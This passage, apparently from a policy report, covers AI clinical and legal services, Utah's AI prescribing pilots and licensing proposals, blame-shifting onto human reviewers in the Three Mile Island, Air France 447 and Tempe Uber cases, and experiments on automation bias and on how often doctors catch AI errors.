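Doctronic was still in its first phase about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its initial term ran to October 2026, and the state must decide on any extension. Utah has meanwhile expanded the wider programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

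Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, also have agreements covering refills. Nolla Health may go further and use AI to diagnose mild acne and choose a cream. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. The system must turn away children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne, and it cannot prescribe pills. A serious adverse event would return it to full human review. These rules are stricter than Doctronic's original ones, which makes sense because a refill, unlike Nolla's prescriptions, begins with a human prescriber's decision.

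### Licensing a company or authorising a task

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to make such arrangements permanent. Version 2.1 of its model bill, the AI Clinical Services Act, published in September 2026, would let companies be licensed to provide healthcare through AI. The AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

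Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the main provisions. A new company would receive a two-year provisional licence, and a full one once its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state failed to decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. A board appointed by the governor would need a two-thirds vote to pass any rule that materially narrowed what AI providers could do, and other licensing boards could not restrict the use of those providers' services.

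States already license hospitals and pharmacies, so licensing a company is not strange in itself. The bill would establish a provider–patient relationship when a patient relies on the service, which should make it easier to sue the company for malpractice. But it would cap damages for pain and suffering for some participants, and the doctor serving as a company's medical director would not automatically be liable for the AI's outputs. The automatic licence is the weakest provision. Supporters of autonomous AI argue that evidence should replace the professional's signature, but this provision could let a company start treating patients because a state agency was slow.

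The AMA published a competing framework in October 2026, two weeks before its brief on liability. The framework says an AI system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. The AMA uses "licensure" to mean permission for a system to operate in a "defined clinical capacity", not a licence to practise medicine. For example, a regulator might approve Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions for a particular class of drug, but the company would need further approval before using it to diagnose high blood pressure.

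Authorising one task at a time seems safer, because evidence about refills does not show that a system can diagnose. It also suits doctors, who would keep every task not yet authorised for AI. The Cicero Institute accuses the traditional professions of protecting their economic interests, but Nonalgorithmic points out that the institute's own bill protects those of AI companies. A legislature could reduce both problems by having an independent body run the tests and publish the results.

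States alone cannot authorise AI to prescribe, because federal law also limits who may prescribe. This may be one reason Utah requires a licensed doctor's name on every AI renewal. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. The House sent the bill to committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A 2023 version lapsed too. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor, has drafted a separate bill, the PATIENT AI Act, which is at an earlier stage.

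### Legal advice without a lawyer

American states also restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with exceptions such as people representing themselves. Definitions vary, but they usually include advising someone on their particular situation and drafting documents to suit it. Anyone can normally publish general legal information or sell blank forms. A chatbot that explains how eviction works resembles a book, but one that reads a tenant's lease, chooses a defence and writes the reply to the landlord's claim is doing much of a lawyer's job.

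In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that selling *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people prepare wills and contracts, amounted to practising law without a licence. The Texas legislature promptly exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeal court set aside the ruling. Legislators could exempt AI services on the same condition, but a notice would not make the AI's advice more accurate.

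Scarcity is at least as strong an argument in law as in medicine. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For many of them the alternative to a chatbot is no advice, so a rule that protects them from bad advice may also deprive them of useful advice.

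In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago over a different kind of harm. It alleged that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. Nippon said it had to spend money responding to her many baseless filings, and asked for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI denied the claims.

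Nippon was the woman's opponent, not a client who had received bad advice, so its claim does not fit well under rules intended mainly to protect clients. She was also entitled to represent herself. But the complaint describes a harm that a test of the chatbot might miss. Even if most users were satisfied with its advice, their opponents and the courts would still have to deal with any worthless claims it encouraged.

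Utah has an alternative in law, too, where its Supreme Court has since 2020 allowed approved companies to offer legal services that the usual rules would forbid, provided they report data on harm to consumers. An AI legal service could in principle earn approval this way, as Doctronic is trying to do in medicine. But the data could miss some harm, because a tenant whose chatbot overlooked a good defence may lose the case, blame the law and never complain.

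## The case that a named human reviewer can shield institutions and leave the public exposed

Requiring a person to approve what an AI system produces is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Critics argue that if the reviewer cannot realistically catch the system's mistakes, this requirement does little to protect the public and gives the organisation that chose the system someone to blame.

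### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, but that this protects the technology's reputation instead of the human. This can result from how engineers divide up the work and how reporters cover an accident, without anyone planning it.

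One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error.

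The operators made mistakes, but they had bad information. No instrument showed them the level of cooling water directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe because they did not want to shut the reactor down, and workers had orders to test valves in a way that saved time and money. A presidential commission recognised many of these problems but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish points out that "human error" in such accounts usually means errors by the operators, not by the system's designers.

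Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left two fairly junior pilots in control. They had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the angle soon became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. Each time the pilot lowered the nose, the reading became plausible again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

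American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the fact that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so the crew was the only part of the system that could officially have failed in this crash. Still, Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react. They had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, though the cockpit's design and their lack of practice made that control hard to use.

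Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell that an overdose had happened unless the patient complained of pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had traced the fault to the software, and the manufacturer took most of the blame. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and highly publicised, and when they knew at the time that something was wrong.

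The missed tumour in the opening case has features of both kinds of accident. It emerged slowly, which allows time to investigate the software properly. But the radiologist, unlike the Therac-25 technicians, had the evidence on the screen.

### The Tempe crash

The first fatal crash involving a fully self-driving car is a harder case for Elish's idea, because the operator was careless. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges.

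The main evidence comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB therefore named her distraction as the probable cause.

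But Uber had made such a lapse both more likely and more dangerous:

- Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and not to brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer prevent.
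- It had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, which might have prevented the crash.
- About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- It had cameras that could show whether operators were using their phones, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

The NTSB also found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures. They tend to monitor a machine less closely when it is usually right, a problem called automation complacency, which gets worse as the machine gets more reliable. A company that relies on one person to watch a mostly reliable car should expect that person's attention to drift.

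A county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Fortune, 2019), but prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Uber still faced some consequences, as it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona.

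It was reasonable to blame Vasquez, who controlled what she did that evening. But Uber controlled the conditions she worked in, and blaming only her would leave out most of the decisions that could have prevented the death. Many accidents seem closer to this case than to Elish's definition, in which people wrongly blame someone who had little control.

Elish was also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a named person can be a poor shield under the law. Because a hospital can be vicariously liable for its employees' mistakes, a named radiologist shields it better if the radiologist belongs to an independent practice. A named doctor also shields a developer that can argue that the doctor made the medical decision, as in the Alabama heart-screening case. A claim based on the radiologist's mistake may succeed without anyone examining why the hospital bought the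 tool or how it set the workload.

### When the rules require a human

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a similar criticism of public policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee algorithms in government decisions. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

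Green argues that people often cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they struggle to recognise when an algorithm is wrong. The policies can also do harm. An agency that wants to use an inaccurate or biased algorithm can reassure critics that an official will make the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official.

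Green cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match, after which the blame shifted to frontline staff. As in Tempe, they probably deserved some of it, since police can look for other evidence before arresting someone. But disciplining a detective doesn't stop the software from producing more false matches.

Green wants institutions to justify their systems in two stages, not simply to remove the human reviewers. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which reviewers count as a safeguard until someone shows that they are failing.

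A hospital could produce this kind of evidence before putting a scan-reading tool into use. It could mix scans with known tumours into the radiologists' normal work, attach AI drafts that miss those tumours, and count how many drafts the radiologists correct. If they corrected only 40%, the hospital would have to slow the pace, find a better tool or explain why 40% was enough. The test would cost money that small hospitals may not have, and hospitals would need to repeat it after major software updates. Public approval is also easier to arrange for a police department than for a private hospital, where a regulator would probably have to represent the public. Even so, the proposal would require hospitals to show whether the review works, which is the most useful thing to know about a reviewer.

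### Why doctors attract the blame

Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, and two co-authors described how this problem affects doctors in a 2025 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*. According to a summary in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they argue that doctors face an "almost superhuman" burden because hospitals expect them to use AI to reduce errors but leave them to decide when to follow or overrule it. A doctor can go wrong by trusting bad advice or ignoring good advice, and often cannot tell whether the advice is good because the system does not reveal how it reached its recommendation.

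In research on bad outcomes involving AI, people consistently saw doctors as more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes the explanation that people think the doctor controls how the technology is used, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator".

This explanation is plausible, because patients meet the doctor, not the committee that bought the software. But it also supports the AMA's complaint, because people seem to think doctors have more control over AI than they do. Opinions about liability don't determine verdicts, but jurors may well bring the same assumptions to court.

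Myers and his co-authors want hospitals to take on more of the work, and suggest checklists for judging AI output, training on simulated cases, and tracking patients' outcomes to find out where a tool helps and where it misleads. Tracking is probably the most valuable of these, because one radiologist sees too few missed tumours to notice that most are near the top of the lung. Checklists could backfire if a hospital adds them without adding time, because they give doctors more to do and create a record of every step they skip.

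### What could be lost without the reviewer

Even a weak reviewer may prevent some harm. Green acknowledges a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. They could use what they knew about a family as well as the algorithm's score.

The value of a weak reviewer depends partly on how the review changes the organisation's behaviour. In an invented example, a hospital's tool misses 100 tumours a year and its hurried radiologists catch 30 of them, leaving 70 undetected. If the hospital dropped the review and kept the same tool, all 100 would go undetected. But suppose that, without reviewers to rely on, the hospital would have tested tools more carefully and bought one that misses only 60. Its patients would then be better off than with the worse tool and the reviewers. Using the better tool with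 the same reviewers would leave only 42 tumours undetected, if the reviewers caught the same share. Green's claim that oversight legitimises bad systems therefore supports testing both the tool and the review, but gives little reason to abolish the review.

In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a study that included focus groups, patients consistently said that a doctor should remain responsible and that AI should only support the doctor. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The doctors agreed that responsibility stayed with them, but were uneasy about answering for tools they did not control. One wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought this unlikely.

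If a legislature removed the named doctor without making anyone else liable, an injured patient could be worse off. She would lose both the defendant who is easiest to identify and any claim against the hospital that depended on the doctor's negligence. Utah's draft law tries to avoid this by letting patients sue whoever controls a system that acts without prior review.

Professionals who risk being sued or losing their licence also have a reason to refuse bad tools, and they are often well placed to recognise them. The AMA's campaign to make AI companies disclose performance data and carry insurance suggests that the risk of blame can lead a profession to demand better products. Safety drivers and plant operators have no comparable organisation to bargain with developers. But doctors who fear liability may refuse good tools as well, and their fear does little for patients if the hospital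 can overrule the refusal.

### What a reviewer needs in order to be responsible

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. They define oversight as a deliberate activity and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a more practical test than asking whether a human was involved. An overseer must understand enough to recognise when to step in and have enough control to do so. The organisation must provide time, resources and clear duties.

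| What the reviewer needs | Safety driver in Tempe | Radiologist in the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | Yes; investigators found no problem with her knowledge of it | Only if someone has explained which tumours the tool tends to miss |
| Power to intervene | Yes; she could brake or steer | Yes, if the hospital lets radiologists reject a draft without penalty |
| Time and resources | Two to four seconds if attentive, with no second operator to help | Depends on how many scans the hospital assigns to each shift |
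| Clear duties | Yes, but supervisors rarely checked that operators carried them out | Not if the hospital demands a full reading at a pace that makes one impossible |

Some failures cannot be detected or fixed by a single reviewer, even one with plenty of time. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish correcting individual outputs from monitoring a system over many cases. The radiologist can correct one patient's report, but someone else has to compare thousands of reports with later diagnoses, notice a pattern and have the authority to withdraw the tool or get it retrained. If the hospital gives nobody that job, it is unreasonable to treat the radiologist's signature as a promise that the tool works.

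In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) extend responsibility to people who act before the system does. They discuss AI agents, which may take so many small steps that reviewing each one would make the agent pointless. They propose that whoever deploys an agent should set its rules and limits in advance, decide when it must hand over to a human, and inspect the results afterwards. They argue that the deployer should answer for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because the deployer had the chance to take precautions.

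The same reasoning could apply to the hospital manager who chose the scan-reading tool and set the radiologists' pace. Like the radiologist, the manager had a chance to prevent the missed tumour, and would owe the patient an explanation of those decisions. But this moral duty would not by itself entitle the patient to compensation.

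## Whether experts catch the mistakes AI makes

Hospitals that rely on radiologists to check AI drafts depend on their catch rate, the share of AI errors that a reviewer detects and corrects. In experiments where researchers planted wrong AI advice, doctors' catch rates ranged from about 20% to 60%. However, a large Swedish trial found that radiologists detected more breast cancers with AI than without it. The value of review also depends on how often reviewers overrule the AI when it is right.

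### Why it is hard to check a machine that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate whatever they can, then leave a human operator to watch for failures. But experiments showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A radiologist can probably also sign a report without noticing what it says.

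The half-hour limit may not apply to radiologists, who see a new image every few minutes, but another of Bainbridge's points does. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it works properly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more information than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

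Checking AI's work is manageable when the reviewer can test the answer independently with less effort than redoing the work. Lawyers can do this for citations and engineers can do it for loads, but the radiologist in the opening case has no such test.

Careful checking can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which operators did worse with computer help, because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well. Bainbridge also warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. This is a reason for hospitals to be careful about testing radiologists by planting flawed drafts among real ones. An occasional test seems reasonable, but constant testing might lead radiologists to distrust a good tool.

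### Complacency and automation bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on two related problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Automation complacency, the problem behind the Tempe crash, tends to appear when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

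Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a second radiologist who sees the same AI draft will catch what the first one missed.

Either problem could explain the missed tumour. A radiologist who has signed 300 correct drafts in a row may only glance at the top of the lungs, which would be complacency. Another may look in the right place, see a faint smudge and decide it is a blood vessel because the draft reports nothing unusual, which would be automation bias. The signed report would look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Fewer scans and interruptions might reduce complacency. To reduce automation bias, the hospital could hide the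 draft until the radiologist had recorded an independent reading, but this would lose much of the time the tool was meant to save. The two problems also overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention.

### What happens when doctors get wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

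| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Approximate total for the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would have scored 70%. By this measure, only the very experienced radiologists did better than the supposed AI, by about one percentage point.

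These numbers are not a good estimate of how often radiologists catch AI errors in ordinary practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, notes that the planted errors were far more frequent than those of tools in clinical use and that no patient's health was at stake. Radiologists may catch more errors in practice because they take more care with real patients, but they may also catch fewer because they become less watchful when a tool is wrong once in a hundred scans instead of three times in ten. The experiment is stronger evidence that experience reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

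A British study is closer to the opening case, because the AI failed to flag cancers instead of giving a wrong rating. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not flagged them. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the eye movements support Parasuraman and Manzey's view that attention is central to the problem.

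Doctors also make more mistakes when a chatbot gives them bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors were offered ChatGPT's original recommendations, and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

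Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of the errors, because the second group also had three cases with sound recommendations. If it did as well as the first group on those three, its top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed recommendations.

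That estimate of 62% includes doctors who never consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the bad advice may have done worse. The doctors in the trial also had more than 12 minutes per case, which a radiologist with hundreds of scans to read does not have. Sánchez points out that the trial had no group of untrained doctors. The trial shows that a 20-hour course did not fully protect doctors from bad advice, but the course may still have helped.

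Experts can also miss mistakes made by other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Lenden Webb, the supervising lawyer fined in *Hill v. Workday*, had likewise trusted a colleague's work without checking it. Requiring people to check AI output may therefore expose an existing weakness in supervision.

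Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had used the model routinely, but its poor performance had gone unrecognised. They might have correctly dismissed many false alarms without learning how many patients the model had missed.

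All of these experiments tested doctors, and their results may not carry over to lawyers and engineers. Court records don't show how often lawyers catch fake citations, because they leave out the ones lawyers removed before filing. Researchers could plant errors in AI-drafted briefs, including a fake case, a misdescribed real case and the omission of a good defence, and count how many the lawyers catch. A similar test for engineers could use designs with a wrong dimension, an overloaded connection and a mistaken assumption about the soil.

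### Where doctors do better with AI

The strongest evidence in favour of AI comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly divided about 106,000 women having routine mammograms into two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI estimated each woman's risk of cancer and used it to decide whether one radiologist or two should read the images. Sánchez summarises the results:

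| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also reduced the number of readings by about 44%. Interval cancers are those doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next appointment. They are the most useful outcome for judging whether anyone catches the errors, because they include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The group with AI had slightly fewer, but the range of statistical uncertainty ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the researchers concluded only that AI was not meaningfully worse. None of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from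 breast cancer.

The MASAI trial is good evidence that AI can replace some expert reading without missing more cancers. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence that experts are unnecessary. It also does not show how many of the AI's mistakes those radiologists corrected. The trial tested one AI system in one national programme, so a hospital that uses a different tool or allows less time for each reading cannot assume the same results.

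AI has also helped doctors find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) during colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious areas on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it. In a second trial, of 1,058 patients, the rate was 29.1% with software and 20.3% without.

The Sánchez review suggests that these tools help because they draw attention to a specific spot, which the doctor can inspect quickly. A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check because doing so takes much of the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. This explanation has not been tested directly, but it fits the results fairly well and would also explain why a flagged area in a colonoscopy seems to help more than a complete draft report might.

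*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no clear benefit from giving doctors a chatbot. The trial randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose complex written cases using their usual reference materials, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The researchers suggested that some doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to use good advice than of what current AI can do.

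AI advice may also help some doctors more than others. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the advice also matters. Radiology advice in two common formats, a standard answer and a list of possible diagnoses, did not clearly improve doctors' accuracy.

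### When the AI is better than the reviewer

AI may now be much better at some kinds of diagnosis than the doctor available to check its work. In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors who propose and debate diagnoses. The system and human doctors were given simulated cases in which they could ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while generalist doctors with reference materials were right 36% of the time, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On cases from an emergency department, the system was right 80% of the time and the doctors were right 47% of the time.

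The simulation compared doctors with Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, working separately on hard cases, so it did not measure how often doctors would catch the system's mistakes. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) repeats TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish whether patients would fare better.

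Even so, the scores suggest that this would be hard. Suppose a generalist is equally likely to solve a hard case whether or not the AI solves it. In 100 cases, a doctor who always overruled the AI in favour of their own diagnosis would fix about six errors and introduce about 53. In reality, the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for doctors too, so the doctor might fix even fewer.

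Doctors can still catch some of the AI's mistakes. A doctor who could not have thought of a rare disease may be able to order the blood test that confirms or excludes it. A generalist can also notice that the AI has the wrong patient's notes or has ignored an allergy. But these checks rely on information from outside the AI's reasoning. A doctor who only considers whether the diagnosis sounds right has little chance of improving on a system that is right more than twice as often.

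Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of many experiments found that people and AI working together often did worse than the better of the two alone, according to Yang and Ma's *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (2026). The losses were concentrated in decision tasks where one was much better than the other. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone.

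A doctor and an AI achieve what Gaube and colleagues call synergy when together they do better than either would alone. This is a demanding test, which requires people to correct the AI when it is wrong and trust it when it is right. A team can fail it and still do better than the doctor would without AI, which may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool. But a hospital deciding whether to keep the doctor as a reviewer has to compare the team with the AI alone.

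Medical Economics also describes a tendency opposite to automation bias, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even after learning it is more accurate than they are. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The same doctor could therefore accept a wrong draft late in a busy shift and reject a correct one that contradicts a diagnosis they have already made.

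### When review does more harm than good

If all errors are equally serious, review helps only when the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 reports, of which 30 are wrong and 970 are correct, and the radiologist wrongly overrides 1% of the correct ones, adding about ten errors. A radiologist who catches 70% of the wrong reports fixes 21 errors, so about 19 remain after the new ones are added. One who catches only 25% fixes 7.5, which leaves about 32 errors, more than the original 30.

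In general, review reduces the number of errors when

catch rate × share of outputs that are wrong > wrong-override rate × share of outputs that are correct

In this example, the radiologist has to catch about 32% of the errors to break even. The experiments fall on both sides of that line:

| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Errors left per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 30 |
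| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 34 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 32 |
| British screening readers, with AI prompts | 39% | 28 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 46% | 26 |
| Qazi and colleagues, rough estimate | 62% | 21 |
| British screening readers, without AI prompts | 71% | 18 |

The table combines these catch rates with an assumed error rate of 3% and wrong-override rate of 1%, so it shows only how much the catch rate matters. The two British results suggest that hiding the prompts until readers have finished could turn a small benefit into a large one.

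The wrong-override rate can matter even more. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists gave the wrong rating to between 18% and 20% of the images for which the AI's suggestion was correct. At that rate, they would introduce at least 170 errors per 1,000 reports, far more than the 30 they could remove by catching every AI error. The rate is almost certainly lower for decisions about whether a scan shows a tumour, because the study used a rating scale, on which experts often disagree by a step or two. But a hospital should still measure both rates, because any amount of review would look beneficial if it counted only the errors that radiologists fixed.

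As AI gets more accurate, expert review becomes harder to justify. If a tool were wrong 10% of the time, a radiologist who wrongly overrode 1% of its correct reports would need to catch only 9% of its errors to fix as many reports as they spoiled. If the tool were wrong 1% of the time, the radiologist would need to catch 99%. Growing complacency would make catching that many even less likely.

Whether review helps also depends on how serious the errors are. Suppose the 7.5 errors fixed at a 25% catch rate are all missed tumours, and the ten errors added are all unnecessary follow-up scans. Most patients would probably accept that trade. But if the radiologist corrects minor measurements and sometimes dismisses a real tumour that the AI had found, the review could be harmful even if it reduces total errors. Hospitals should count missed tumours, false alarms and minor corrections separately.

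A hospital can also reduce wrong overrides by sending cases where a doctor disagrees with the AI to a second doctor. In Utah's prescription pilot, second doctors approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first doctors had questioned. Some of those approvals may have been mistakes, but a hospital would at least get another opinion before replacing the AI's answer. This costs much less than having two doctors review everything, but it doesn't catch AI errors that the first doctor misses.

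These numbers help explain why the lawyers' rule works better for citations than it might for diagnoses. A lawyer who looks up a case in a reliable database will almost never conclude that a real case is fake, so the wrong-override rate is close to zero. Checking citations would reduce errors even if lawyers caught only a quarter of the fake cases and the AI rarely invented any. Judging whether a legal argument is sound is more like reading a scan, because even an experienced lawyer can reject a good argument or accept a bad one.

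## Whether liability makes reviewers check or defer

Liability gives radiologists a financial reason to look for tumours, since they may have to pay for those they miss. That incentive is weakened because most patients injured by negligence never sue. Liability may also encourage doctors to defer to AI, because experiments with mock jurors suggest that a doctor who disagrees with an AI system can be more exposed to liability than one who has no AI.

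### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

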